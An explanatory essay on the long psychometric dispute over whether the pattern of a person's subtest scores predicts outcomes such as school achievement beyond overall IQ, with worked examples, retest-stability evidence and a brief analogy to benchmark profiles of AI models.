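# Does the Shape of a Cognitive Profile Predict Outcomes Beyond General Intelligence?

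## General intelligence, test profiles and the question in dispute

A cognitive profile is the full set of scores that one person obtains on a battery of mental tests, such as defining words, copying patterns with blocks and repeating strings of digits. The battery also yields an overall score, of which the full-scale IQ is the best known. Two people with the same IQ can have very different profiles. Clinicians, teachers and employers have long hoped that these differences could explain why a child of average intelligence cannot read, or show which of two equally able recruits would make the better mechanic. Critics reply that once the overall score is known, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses adds almost nothing to predictions of how a person will fare. Psychologists have argued over this since the 1940s. AI researchers now face a version of the same question, because AI models are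 also scored on many tests and have strong and weak points.

### Why mental tests correlate

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests are very different. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of the adult Wechsler intelligence test, counts it among the most replicated findings in the field. Charles Spearman, who first described it at the start of the twentieth century, proposed that a single function underlies all the tests and called it g, the general factor.

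Each test score can be modelled as the person's standing on g multiplied by a weight (the test's "loading"), plus a remainder specific to that test. If the remainders of different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a block puzzle with a loading of 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.48. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance, or differences between people, on that test that g accounts for, which is 64 per cent for the vocabulary test and 36 per cent for the block puzzle. Factor analysis starts from the table of correlations and searches for the loadings that best reproduce it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests.

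The remaining half or so of the variance is partly measurement error and partly specific abilities, meaning abilities narrower than g. A single factor never quite reproduces the table of correlations. Two verbal tests usually correlate more closely than their loadings on g would imply, and so do two tests of speed. Researchers after Spearman therefore added group factors for families of similar tests. These factors also correlate positively with one another, which puts g at the top of a hierarchy. Most researchers accept this hierarchy as a description, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* reports, but they still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed.

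General intelligence may not be a single thing. Under the sampling theory, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, every test draws on many elementary processes, and scores correlate simply because any two tests share some of them. The correlations would disappear if anyone could build tests that each measured only one process, though *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* doubts that anyone can. In a third account, mutualism, abilities help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn more words. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and the better reasoners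 gained more in vocabulary, a pattern that the rival models did not predict. This is decent evidence that coupling occurs, but a study of two abilities over so short a period, late in development, cannot show that coupling produced the whole positive manifold.

This disagreement matters less for prediction than one might expect, because all three accounts lead to positive correlations between tests, and so to a general factor and an overall score that approximates it fairly well. They differ over what a profile is. If g causes test performance, a profile is what remains of the scores after the effect of g is removed. If g is instead a consequence of the scores, a kind of average, then the separate abilities are fundamental and the overall score is a convenient summary of them. People on each side of the profile dispute tend to lean towards one of these views, which affects how they interpret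 the same regression.

### How a battery is built

Modern batteries follow the hierarchy. Each subtest is a single kind of task, a few related subtests combine into an index score, and the subtests together give the overall score. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), published in 2014, has ten primary subtests, two for each of five indexes: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning (working out rules in unfamiliar material), working memory and processing speed. The publisher scales each index so that the average child of a given age scores 100 and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. Much of the dispute concerned the WISC-III of 1991, which had four indexes and also reported a verbal IQ and a performance IQ.

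Combining subtests averages out some of the chance error in each, so scores generally become more reliable but less specific toward the top of the hierarchy. Someone who wants to know about a child's memory for digits has to rely on a noisier, lower-level score, and much of the argument about profiles comes from this trade-off.

### Elevation, scatter and shape

"Profile" is a loose word, and the dispute makes little sense until it is taken apart. Raymond Cattell divided the information in a profile into level, scatter and shape in 1949, as Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, recounts. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser worked on the problem in a technical report, *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis* (1952), and their journal article of 1953 fixed the terms that most writers use. Barrett (2003), in *Person-Target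 Profiling*, gives the formulas. For a profile of n scores x₁ to xₙ:

- Elevation is the mean of the scores, x̄.
- Scatter is the square root of the summed squared deviations from that mean, √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². This is the standard deviation of the person's own scores multiplied by √n.
- Shape is what remains in each score after subtracting the elevation and dividing by the scatter, (xᵢ − x̄) / scatter.

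Take two children, Ada and Ben, who sit the same five indexes.

| Index | Ada | Ben | Ada's deviation | Ben's deviation | Ada's shape | Ben's shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 115 | 85 | +15 | −15 | +0.59 | −0.59 |
| Visual spatial | 110 | 90 | +10 | −10 | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Fluid reasoning | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory | 90 | 110 | −10 | +10 | −0.39 | +0.39 |
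| Processing speed | 85 | 115 | −15 | +15 | −0.59 | +0.59 |

Both children have an elevation of 100, and their squared deviations each add up to 650, which makes the scatter 25.5 for both. But their shapes are exact opposites, and the correlation between the two profiles is −1. The deviation columns contain ipsative scores, which are scores expressed relative to the person's own average. These are much less reliable than the scores they come from.

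The pair's real IQs would differ slightly, because the full-scale IQ on the fifth edition gives some indexes more weight than others. It uses seven subtests: two verbal, two of fluid reasoning, and one from each of the other indexes. Ada, whose best index is verbal, would score a few points higher. An overall score can therefore depend slightly on the shape of the profile.

Whether two profiles count as alike depends on which components the statistic keeps. Suppose a third child, Cleo, scores ten points below Ada on everything. The correlation between their profiles is 1, because a correlation discards elevation and scatter. Barrett shows the same thing by comparing a person with a target profile on twelve scales. The ordinary correlation is 0.99, but the intraclass correlation, which differences in level also reduce, is 0.35 on the raw scores. It rises to 0.79 once elevation is removed and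 to 0.99 once scatter is removed too. A recruiter who reports that an applicant "matches the profile" of a good employee could mean any of these kinds of match.

Budescu defines shape more coarsely, as the rank order of the scores. This limits five scores to 120 possible shapes, but it gives a child who scores 102, 101, 100, 99 and 98 the same shape as Ada, and a two-point drop on one test could change that child's shape. Cronbach and Gleser's version keeps the relative sizes of the peaks and dips. However, it can also make trivial differences look as large as Ada's, because it divides by the scatter, which may be very small.

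### What it means to predict something more

A criterion is the outcome someone wants to predict, such as a reading score next year or a supervisor's rating. Researchers usually measure how well a prediction works by explained variance, the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome. A correlation of 0.3 explains 9 per cent of the variance, and a correlation of 0.7 explains 49 per cent. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction when added to what is already known. Researchers usually report it as the rise in explained variance, ΔR².

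To find it they fit a regression in two steps. The first uses only the overall score:

predicted reading = a + b × overall score

The second adds the profile, usually as index or subtest scores, or as deviations from the child's own average:

predicted reading = a + b × overall score + c₁ × deviation₁ + c₂ × deviation₂ + …

If the overall score is the plain average of five indexes, only four of the deviations from it can enter the regression, because the five sum to zero and any four determine the fifth. ΔR² is the difference in explained variance between the regression's two steps.

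The first step predicts the same reading score for Ada and Ben, 100 on a test with the same scale as the IQ. If verbal comprehension matters for reading beyond the overall score, and each point of verbal deviation is worth 0.2 of a reading point, the second step predicts 103 for Ada and 97 for Ben. If verbal deviations in the population have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to the overall score, this term explains an additional (0.2 × 10)² / 15², or 1.8 per cent, of the variance in reading. That share is small despite the six-point gap between Ada and Ben because most children have flatter profiles, so the term barely changes their predictions. Even if the whole equation explains half the variance in reading, its typical error is still above ten points, which could easily hide a six-point difference between two children.

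Defenders of profiles object to the choice to enter the overall score first. Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002), in *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*, point out that the full-scale IQ and the index scores come largely from the same subtests. The analysis credits the variance they share to whichever is entered first, leaving little for the other to explain. In earlier work, the same group entered the index scores first and found that IQ then added little.

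That result is true and close to inevitable. Anyone who knows all the index scores can calculate the IQ almost exactly, so adding the IQ after them barely improves prediction. But nobody could work out from Ada's IQ of 100 that she is slow and verbal. Testing whether a profile adds to an overall score means entering the overall score first, and one number is also easier to interpret than four. Fiorello and colleagues do have a point about explanation. Entering g first does not show that g accounts for the shared variance, and a small ΔR² does not prove that specific abilities have no effect.

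### From scatter analysis to "just say no"

Clinicians began interpreting profiles soon after tests with subtests became available. In 1945 David Rapaport and colleagues at the Menninger Clinic in Kansas began publishing *Diagnostic Psychological Testing*, which systematized what they called scatter analysis. They took a patient's vocabulary score as a baseline, on the view that mental illness disturbs vocabulary least, and measured how far the other subtest scores differed from it. They believed that particular patterns indicated particular disorders, including schizophrenia. The name is slightly misleading because, in Cronbach and Gleser's terms, the method relied on shape at least as much as on scatter.

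In the following decades the practice spread from psychiatry to special education, where psychologists looked for patterns that would identify children with learning difficulties. Alan Kaufman gave it its most influential form in *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R* (1979). The examiner starts with the full-scale IQ, moves down to the broader part scores, and then looks for subtests that depart from the child's own average. If several low subtests seem to need the same skill, the examiner forms a hypothesis and checks it against schoolwork, behaviour and other tests before drawing conclusions for teaching. Kaufman intended this to be more disciplined than the practice of Rapaport's readers, who had looked up patterns.

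Interpreting a test profile often leads to long-term advice. Watkins, an American school psychologist and one of the method's most persistent critics, notes that the popular systems lead to recommendations about teaching styles, curricular materials and learning environments. Such advice makes sense only if the strengths it is based on last for months or years, a condition that Cronbach and Richard Snow had already set out in 1977.

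In 1990 Paul McDermott, John Fantuzzo and Joseph Glutting openly attacked subtest analysis, telling psychologists to "just say no" to it, a slogan borrowed from the American anti-drug campaign. As Fiorello and colleagues summarise the position, psychologists should interpret only the full-scale IQ. In 1997 Glutting and others reported regressions in which WISC-III index scores added little to the prediction of school achievement. In 2000 Marley Watkins reviewed a large body of negative findings and called profile analysis a shared professional myth. *Profile Patterns* (2000), in the same journal issue, is milder. It also finds that subtest patterns have modest reliability and weak relationships with achievement and diagnosis, but it allows cautious interpretation alongside other information about the student.

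Few practitioners were persuaded. In a national survey that Steven Pfeiffer and colleagues published in 2000, 89 per cent of school psychologists said that they used index scores, subtest profile analysis or both when interpreting the WISC-III. That figure includes psychologists who only reported the four index scores as well as those who based a theory on one relatively low subtest score. It is also not a reliable guide to current practice. *Test use and assessment practices of school psychologists in the United States* (Benson, Floyd and colleagues, 2019) drew on a national survey from 2017 and found that practice had changed a good deal, largely because psychologists had replaced weak tests and methods with better-supported ones.

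The defenders also argued that when a child's indexes differ widely, the overall score is an average that does not describe the child. Fiorello and colleagues took 873 children from the WISC-III standardisation sample with IQs between 80 and 120 and split them by whether any two of their four indexes differed significantly. At least one pair did for 707 children (81 per cent). The researchers then divided the variance in full-scale IQ into a part that the indexes shared and parts unique to each. Among the 166 children with flat profiles, 89 per cent of the variance was shared and 9 per cent was unique. Among those with variable profiles, 36 per cent was shared and 61 per cent was unique. The component common to all four indexes was 64 per cent in the flat group and 2 per cent in the variable group. The researchers concluded that for about four-fifths of typical children the full-scale IQ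 may not adequately represent global intellectual functioning.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers first sorted the children by whether their indexes agreed, then found that the indexes had much in common in the group whose indexes agreed. Sorting this way would produce some difference between the groups whatever the truth about g. Excluding children below 80 or above 120 further reduces what the indexes share, because it removes those who differ most in general ability. The analysis also includes no outcome measure, which is needed to test prediction. An average can describe a child's abilities poorly and still be the best single predictor of that child's reading.

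### Models in place of people

A psychologist's data form a table with a row for each person, a column for each test and a score in each cell. Data on AI models can take the same form, with models in place of people and benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, in place of tests. A model's elevation is the average of its row, and the same formulas give its scatter and shape. Analysts have also extracted a general factor from the columns. The criterion becomes success on a task the model has not yet attempted, and the practical question is whether someone choosing a model for contract review should look at each model's overall ranking or at the pattern of its scores.

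An analyst should be careful about treating the two tables alike. Test publishers norm each index on a large sample of children, so a score of 110 is the same distance above average on every index. Benchmark scores are usually percentages of tasks solved, and ten points on an easy benchmark may represent less progress than two on a hard one. The analyst therefore has to put the benchmarks on a common scale before interpreting the shape of a model's profile. The models' rows also resemble each other in ways that the children's do not, because a developer may release several versions of one model within a year.

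People who use AI models often call their abilities jagged, because a model can do very hard things and then fail at something a person would find easy. This compares the model with human expectations, whereas shape in Cronbach and Gleser's sense, computed on scaled benchmark scores, compares it with other models. If every model is excellent at algebra and poor at counting objects in a picture, users will find each one jagged, but the models' profiles could all be flat relative to one another. A buyer could then choose among them only by elevation, their average score.

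## What a profile can add in principle, and how stable profiles are

The pattern of a person's scores can improve a prediction only if people differ in pattern and those differences are more than chance error. Simple algebra shows how far both conditions hold, without data on outcomes such as reading or job performance.

### How much variance the overall score leaves

Suppose a battery has k tests, each with a variance of 1, and the tests correlate r with one another on average. The variance of people's total scores is then k, one unit for each test, plus k(k−1)r for the covariances between tests. Elevation is the total divided by k, so its variance is the total's variance divided by k²:

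(k + k(k−1)r) / k² = (1 + (k−1)r) / k

Since each test has a variance of 1, this is also elevation's share of the total variance in the battery. For ten tests that correlate 0.5, the share is (1 + 4.5) / 10, or 55 per cent. For five tests it is 60 per cent. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards r. The same arithmetic applies to a table of AI models and benchmarks.

The remaining 45 per cent consists of deviations from people's own averages, which include both scatter and shape. Some of this is measurement error. A test's reliability is the proportion of its variance that is not error, so if each of the ten tests has a reliability of 0.85, error makes up 15 per cent of the battery's variance. Averaging cancels most of the error in the elevation, which contains only 1.5 of those 15 points. The other 13.5 are in the deviations. Real differences in pattern therefore make up 31.5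 per cent of the battery's variance, and the deviations have a reliability of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the elevation.

So people with the same IQ differ considerably in their abilities, but the size of those differences doesn't determine whether they predict anything. If success in some trade depended only on how far a person's spatial ability exceeded their verbal ability, the elevation of their profile (its average level) would be useless for predicting success, no matter how much of the variance in scores it explained.

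### Why differences between scores are unreliable

Clinicians usually interpret one difference at a time, such as verbal comprehension minus processing speed. If both scores have a variance of 1 and correlate r_xy, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r_xy). The closer the correlation, the less the difference varies, because subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. It does not remove their errors. These add up to (1 − r_xx) + (1 − r_yy), where r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. Taking the error's share away from 1 gives the reliability of the difference:

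(½(r_xx + r_yy) − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate 0.70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.67. On the IQ scale, the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so a gap has to reach about 13 points before a psychologist can be 95 per cent confident that it is not due to measurement error alone. About a quarter of children would have a gap that large between these two tests. Even then, the best estimate of the real gap is two-thirds of the observed one.

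The formula extends to a whole profile. *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores* (Breit, Scherrer and Preckel, 2021) gives a version from a German textbook that replaces the two reliabilities with the average reliability of all the tests, and r_xy with the average correlation between them. For the ten tests above it gives (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is again 0.70. The number of tests isn't in the formula, so adding more tests of the same kind doesn't make the profile more reliable, though it does make the overall score more reliable. The positive correlations between tests that make an overall score useful also make the differences between test scores less reliable.

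Farmer and Kim (2020), in *Difference score reliabilities within the RIAS-2 and WISC-V*, calculated the reliabilities of difference scores on the current Wechsler test for children from its technical manual. Reliabilities ranged from 0.53 to 0.87 for differences between subtests, with a median of 0.70, and from 0.36 to 0.87 for differences between composites, with a median of 0.81. Watkins and Canivez (2022), in *Assessing the Psychometric Utility of IQ Scores*, say a score's reliability should be at least 0.80, and preferably 0.90, before a psychologist uses it to make decisions about an individual child. The typical subtest difference falls short of the lower standard, and the typical composite difference only just meets it.

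Ipsative scores also sum to zero, so a change in one must change others. Suppose Ada, the strongly verbal child in the earlier example, is tired at the end of the session and loses 15 points on processing speed. Her average drops by three points, and her other four deviations each rise by three. She now looks a little more verbal, although her verbal performance has not changed. Ipsative scores also don't show absolute standing. Cleo, who scores ten points below Ada on every index, has the same ipsative scores as Ada.

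### When shape can improve a prediction

An ordinary regression multiplies each score X_j by a weight b_j and adds up the results. Davenport and Davison (2012), in *Quantification of Profiles*, split this sum into a part that depends on elevation and a part that depends on pattern, a method they first proposed in 2002. Write each weight as the average weight b̄ plus a departure from it, and each score as the person's average X̄ plus a deviation. The departures sum to zero, and so do the deviations, so the cross-terms vanish and two terms remain:

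Σb_jX_j = (Σb_j)X̄ + Σ(b_j − b̄)(X_j − X̄)

The first term is elevation multiplied by the sum of the weights. The second is large when the person's peaks fall on the tests with the largest weights. It measures how well a profile matches the pattern that best predicts the criterion. Because it combines shape with scatter, a steep profile of the right shape gets a higher value than a gentle one. If all the weights are equal, the second term is zero for everyone, however uneven their scores, so shape matters in a linear prediction exactly when the best weights differ across tests.

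Suppose a regression for reading gives verbal comprehension six times the weight of processing speed. The weights add up to 0.60 and average 0.12.

| Index | Weight | Weight minus average | Ada's deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 0.30 | +0.18 | +15 | +2.70 |
| Visual spatial | 0.05 | −0.07 | +10 | −0.70 |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory | 0.10 | −0.02 | −10 | +0.20 |
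| Processing speed | 0.05 | −0.07 | −15 | +1.05 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | +3.25 |

Ada's elevation of 100 contributes 60 points, and her pattern adds 3.25. Adding a constant of 40, which puts the average child at 100, gives her a prediction of 103.25. Ben has the same elevation but the opposite pattern, so his prediction is 96.75. Cleo's pattern also adds 3.25 points, but her lower elevation contributes six fewer points than Ada's, so her prediction is 97.25.

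If the five indexes all correlate 0.5, elevation explains 21.6 per cent of the variance in reading in this example, and pattern explains another 2.2 per cent. The weighted sum correlates 0.95 with a plain average of the five indexes, even though the weights differ so much. With the same weights, that correlation would be 0.99 if the indexes correlated 0.8, and 0.79 if they were uncorrelated. When tests correlate highly, a child who is good at the heavily weighted test is usually good at the others too, so changing the weights has little effect on how the children rank.

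The statistician Howard Wainer made this point about regression generally in 1976, arguing that equal weights usually predict almost as well as the best ones. Equal weights can even predict better in a new sample, because researchers have to estimate the best weights, and the estimates partly fit chance features of the original sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from a sample. This gives the overall score an advantage in any comparison with a profile.

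The argument assumes that every test deserves a positive weight, and Davenport and Davison give an example where this is false. They used the transcripts of 10,250 American pupils to predict mathematics scores in the final year of high school from the number of courses each pupil had taken in eight categories. Together, the categories explained 57.4 per cent of the variance in scores. Each advanced course went with a score 6.28 points higher, and each "functional" course, the most elementary kind, with a score 3.59 points lower. The average weight was only 0.68, so the number of courses mattered much less than their type. One pupil who had split three courses' worth of mathematics between standard and advanced courses scored 66. Another, who had taken a basic, a standard and a unified course, scored 45. The courses may not have caused this gap, since the same two pupils had scored 72 and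 42 in eighth grade. But the example shows that, to add a lot, a profile needs some parts that predict higher scores and others that predict lower ones. Mental tests seldom differ in this way, because nearly all of them correlate positively with one another and with achievement.

Clinicians sometimes mean that abilities interact in a way no weighted sum of scores can capture. For instance, poor working memory might harm reading only in children whose verbal ability is also low. Shape could then matter even if the scores had equal weights, but a researcher would have to add the interaction to the regression and show that it replicates in new data.

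### Retesting children's strengths and weaknesses

The algebra above treats reliability as known, but test publishers usually estimate it from one sitting or from two sittings a few weeks apart. Advice on how to teach a child has to hold for longer, so several groups of researchers have tested children twice and checked whether the same strengths and weaknesses appeared both times.

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance divided by the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance. If 80 per cent of children get the same label twice and chance alone would produce 75 per cent, kappa is (80 − 75)/(100 − 75), or 0.2.

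Paul McDermott and colleagues did this in 1992, two years after their "just say no" article, using the WISC-R, the 1974 version of the test. They studied 303 children tested twice in validation studies and 189 tested twice for special education. In both groups, strengths and weaknesses relative to the child's own average recurred at close to chance rates. In 1997 Gregg Macmann and David Barnett used computer simulations to criticize Kaufman's method on similar grounds. Their article called his picture of the psychologist as detective a myth.

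Watkins and Canivez (2004) ran the largest study of this kind, *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*. They asked 2,000 American school psychologists for scores from recent special education re-evaluations, and analysed 579 children with complete results. The children's average age was nine at the first test and almost twelve at the second. Watkins and Canivez followed Kaufman's published rules exactly, labelling each child as strong, weak or average on 12 subtests and on 54 combinations of subtests that textbooks link to abilities such as concentration or planning. The median kappa between the two tests was 0.02 for the subtests and −0.01 for the combinations, and the highest for any combination was 0.14. Agreement on the subtests was no better among the 66 children retested within two years.

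Other classifications of the same children were much more stable. Agreement between testings on whether a child's IQ fell below 70 had a kappa of 0.52, and agreement on low reading and mathematics scores had kappas of about 0.50. A psychologist applying the rules would still have had an average of about six strengths and weaknesses per child to report at each testing.

A kappa of zero is lower than the algebra implies, partly because each child was given one of three labels. A child who falls just beyond a cut-off at nine and just short of it at twelve counts as a disagreement. If children's deviations at the two ages correlate 0.3, and an eighth of the children get each of the two extreme labels, kappa is only about 0.1. The median of zero is therefore more consistent with weak continuity than it seems, though there cannot have been much of it.

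Correlating the differences themselves avoids the problem of cut-offs. In 225 children and adolescents from a neuropsychological clinic who took the WISC-V twice, 2.6 years apart on average, differences between subtests correlated 0.26 across the two testings and differences between composites correlated 0.36. The correlation for full-scale IQ exceeded 0.80. The correlations for differences are far below the medians of 0.70 and 0.81 that Farmer and Kim calculated for the same test, so measurement error as publishers estimate it cannot fully explain the instability. Children must also develop at different rates, or perform differently from one day or examiner to the next. Either way, the differences are a poor basis for a plan meant to last three years.

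In *Long-term stability of the French Wechsler Intelligence Scale*, Doll, Bastien and Lecerf (2022) retested 63 Swiss children on the WISC-V after 1.44 years. Visual spatial ability and processing speed had retest correlations of 0.86 and 0.85, while the correlation for full-scale IQ was below 0.80. With so few children, this order could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that a narrower score is not always less stable. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, a meta-analysis by Breit et al. (2024), found that general intelligence was the most stable ability and that many specific abilities were nearly as stable. Breit et al. expect a retest correlation of at least 0.80 in children only when they are over seven and the interval is short, whereas adults' scores meet that standard for more than five years.

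Stable scores do not guarantee a stable profile. Each specific score depends heavily on general ability, which can keep the score steady while the differences between scores change.

#### Sorting whole profiles into types

Statisticians have tried to make profile analysis work by considering all the subtests at once. In 1999, Timothy Konold and colleagues sorted the 2,200 children of the WISC-III standardisation sample into eight common types. *Long-Term Stability of Membership in a Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children–Third Edition* (Borsuk, Watkins and Canivez, 2006) assigned 585 twice-tested children, from the same postal survey, to the nearest type on each occasion. Distance was the sum of squared differences across ten subtests, and any child far from every type went into a ninth, "unusual" group. After 2.8 years, 282 of the 585 children were still in the same group, a kappa of 0.39.

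That looks much better than zero, but the types differ mainly in elevation. Their average IQs run from 71 to 126, so a child with a stable IQ will tend to stay in the same type even if the pattern of scores changes. Two types with similar overall IQs give a hint about shape. Children in the sixth type had an average IQ of 88, with a verbal IQ of 84 and a performance IQ (the non-verbal half of the test) of 96. Those in the seventh had an average IQ of 86, with a verbal IQ of 91 and a performance IQ of 83. Both types were more stable than chance, with kappas of 0.43 and 0.36, which would be hard to explain if children moved freely between them. Broad imbalances between verbal and non-verbal ability may therefore persist to some degree. The unusual profiles, which clinicians find most interesting, were the least stable, with a kappa of 0.26.

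Profile types are more stable over shorter periods. In a WISC-R study that Borsuk and colleagues describe, 303 children took the test again, mostly after three to five weeks, and agreement on type was 57.5 per cent beyond chance. Short-term kappas were between 0.50 and 0.73 for three other children's batteries, but only 0.22 for the Wechsler test for preschoolers.

#### The best case for stability

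The most favourable retest result comes from a different test, a German battery that gives seven broad ability scores. Breit and colleagues gave it twice in six months to 114 pupils from gifted classes, aged about 14. After controlling for general intelligence, they found retest correlations of 0.49 to 0.69 for the abilities. Agreement between the two sessions on pupils' strengths and weaknesses had kappas between 0.23 and 0.58, except for numerical ability, where no pupil had shown a significant strength or weakness at the first session. The profile as a whole had a reliability of 0.53, based on an average retest correlation of 0.79 and an average correlation of 0.55 between abilities.

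The researchers also report a profile reliability of 0.71 after correcting for the narrow range of ability in gifted classes, which lowers correlations. This is probably too high. They raised the average retest correlation to 0.87 but left the correlation between abilities at 0.55. If that figure also comes from the gifted pupils, as it seems to, it needs the same correction. That would raise it to about 0.67 and lower the reliability of the profile to about 0.6.

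Even so, 0.5 or 0.6 is far from the American results. The German pupils were older, the interval was much shorter, and the scores were broad composites, whereas McDermott's and Watkins's studies mostly examined single subtests or small combinations. Any of these could explain the difference, and no one has varied them one at a time.

### What a significant dip measures

A difference can be reliable and still not measure what its label suggests. In *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses*, de Jong (2023) examined this by simulating a million children on the Dutch WISC-V, so that each child's true abilities were known. He built every subtest score from four independent components: general ability, a broad ability such as working memory, a skill specific to that subtest, and error. The proportions came from the test's technical manual. He then averaged pairs of subtests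 into index scores, subtracted the average of all ten subtests, and flagged as a weakness any deviation that was statistically significant by the manual's criteria.

When a child's index score was flagged as a weakness, the broad ability that the index is meant to measure was also low in 73 per cent of cases for processing speed, 67 per cent for verbal comprehension, and only about 40 per cent for fluid reasoning. Much of the rest came from skills specific to single subtests. These skills are real and may last, but psychologists mostly cannot interpret them. They accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the fluid reasoning deviations, while fluid reasoning itself accounted for 8.5 per cent.

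As a baseline for those hit rates, De Jong's cut-offs for a low ability would pick out roughly a fifth to a quarter of all the simulated children. A flagged weakness in fluid reasoning therefore about doubles the chance that the underlying ability is low, and one in processing speed at least triples it. Both flags carry some information, but neither justifies telling parents flatly that their child has a weakness in that ability.

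The fluid reasoning result also depends heavily on the factor model used for the test. In the model for the WISC-V, fluid reasoning is almost indistinguishable from general intelligence, so very little of it is left once the child's overall level is subtracted. De Jong acknowledges this and notes that other models of the test have a similar problem because their factors also correlate highly.

De Jong disagrees with one argument the critics often make, which dismisses the index scores themselves because general ability accounts for most of their variance. He replies that a vocabulary test is still the best measure of vocabulary, however closely it correlates with everything else, and that under mutualism, where abilities help one another grow, there is no reason to remove what they share. That seems right, and it supports reading a low score as "this child knows few words", but not as "this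 child knows few words compared with her other abilities", because subtracting one score from another removes the shared part whatever its cause.

### Confirming a pattern with other evidence

Kaufman's answer to the reliability problem is that his method requires checking patterns against other information. He wrote in 1994 that a pattern with such support "becomes reliable by virtue of its cross-validation".

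He has a point in principle, because averaging two independent measures of the same difference, each with a reliability of 0.67, gives a reliability of 0.80. A psychologist who suspects a memory problem therefore has a good statistical reason to give a second memory test.

Supporting evidence is hard to keep independent of the profile, because a psychologist who has already seen a dip in working memory will tend to notice the times when the child forgets an instruction. The problem gets worse as the number of patterns grows. If a psychologist follows up six strengths and weaknesses, and each has a one-in-four chance of seeming to find support in the file by coincidence, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 82 per cent. Watkins and Canivez cite research on clinical judgement to argue that psychologists are most prone to error when they combine complex information informally. That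 research counts against Kaufman's claim but does not settle it, because it did not test his procedure. In a direct test, psychologists would write down their confirmed hypotheses, and other psychologists who had not seen the first results would assess the same children a year later.

Until someone shows that the procedure works, it is also unclear what the subtest pattern adds. If a second memory test and the teacher's account both point to poor memory, they may be enough evidence without the subtest pattern.

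### What unreliability rules out

The retest studies are strong evidence against the common practice of giving a child years of special teaching because one or two subtests fell below the child's own average. The same subtests will probably not be labeled as weaknesses at the next assessment. A child who scores 75 on working memory, however, has done poorly compared with other children, and that conclusion is as reliable as the index itself.

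A profile measure can be unreliable and still show small effects across large groups. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the reliability. Suppose a lasting imbalance between abilities has a true correlation of 0.3 with later reading, and a single testing measures the imbalance with a reliability of only 0.36, the retest figure for WISC-V composites. The observed correlation would be 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. That explains about 3 per cent of the variance, too little to base advice about one child on, but a study of a thousand children would detect it easily. A small study could miss it, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that shape does not matter.

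Better measurement can also make difference scores much more reliable. If two long tests each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate only 0.5, the difference between their scores has a reliability of 0.90, which meets even the strict standard for decisions about individuals. Thorough mathematics and verbal examinations come much closer to this than two ten-minute subtests do.

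## School achievement: what profiles add to IQ

School achievement is the outcome with the most evidence, largely because test publishers collect it. An American publisher usually sells an achievement test alongside its intelligence test and gives both to one group of children, called a linking sample, so that psychologists can compare the scores. These data give researchers an IQ, a profile, and reading and mathematics scores for hundreds or thousands of children, a sample large enough to detect small effects even though the differences within a profile are unreliable. The children usually take both tests close together, so "predicting" achievement here mostly means estimating how well a child reads now.

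### Entering elevation, scatter and shape in turn

In the most direct test, *Incremental validity of WISC-III profile elevation, scatter, and shape information*, Watkins and Glutting (2000) split each pupil's subtest profile into the three components that Cronbach and Gleser had defined: elevation, scatter and shape. They entered these one after another into regressions for reading and mathematics. The profiles came from 1,118 ordinary pupils and 538 "exceptional" ones, the American term for pupils with special educational needs.

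Among the ordinary pupils, elevation correlated with achievement at 0.72 to 0.75, explaining 52 to 56 per cent of the variance. Among the exceptional pupils, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.61, or 13 to 37 per cent of the variance. Scatter did not improve the prediction in either group, but shape explained a further 5 to 8 per cent of the variance.

The weaker correlations among exceptional pupils may be partly due to how schools selected them. American schools at the time commonly identified a learning disability when a pupil's achievement fell short of their IQ, and selecting pupils this way weakens the correlation between IQ and achievement.

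Watkins and Glutting concluded that the evidence did not support using either scatter or shape to predict school performance. They were plainly right about scatter, but their conclusion about shape is harsher than their own figures justify. The increment of 5 to 8 per cent for shape is more than twice the 2.2 per cent in the worked example for reading, where verbal comprehension had six times the weight of processing speed, so some subtests must matter much more than others. Chance does not explain this increment well, because representing the shape of ten subtests takes nine terms, and nine terms with no predictive value would add a little over one percentage point in a sample of 538 and less than half a point in a sample of 1,118.

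The critics have a stronger case about individual pupils. Suppose elevation explains 54 per cent of the variance in reading and shape explains another 6 per cent. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, adding shape reduces the typical error of prediction from 10.2 points to 9.5. It would change the predicted score by less than four points for about two-thirds of pupils, and by more than seven for only one in twenty. A similar increment is proportionally larger where elevation predicts poorly. If elevation explained only 13 per cent of the variance and shape added 5 percentage points, the explained variance would rise by more than a third, though four-fifths of the variance would still be unexplained.

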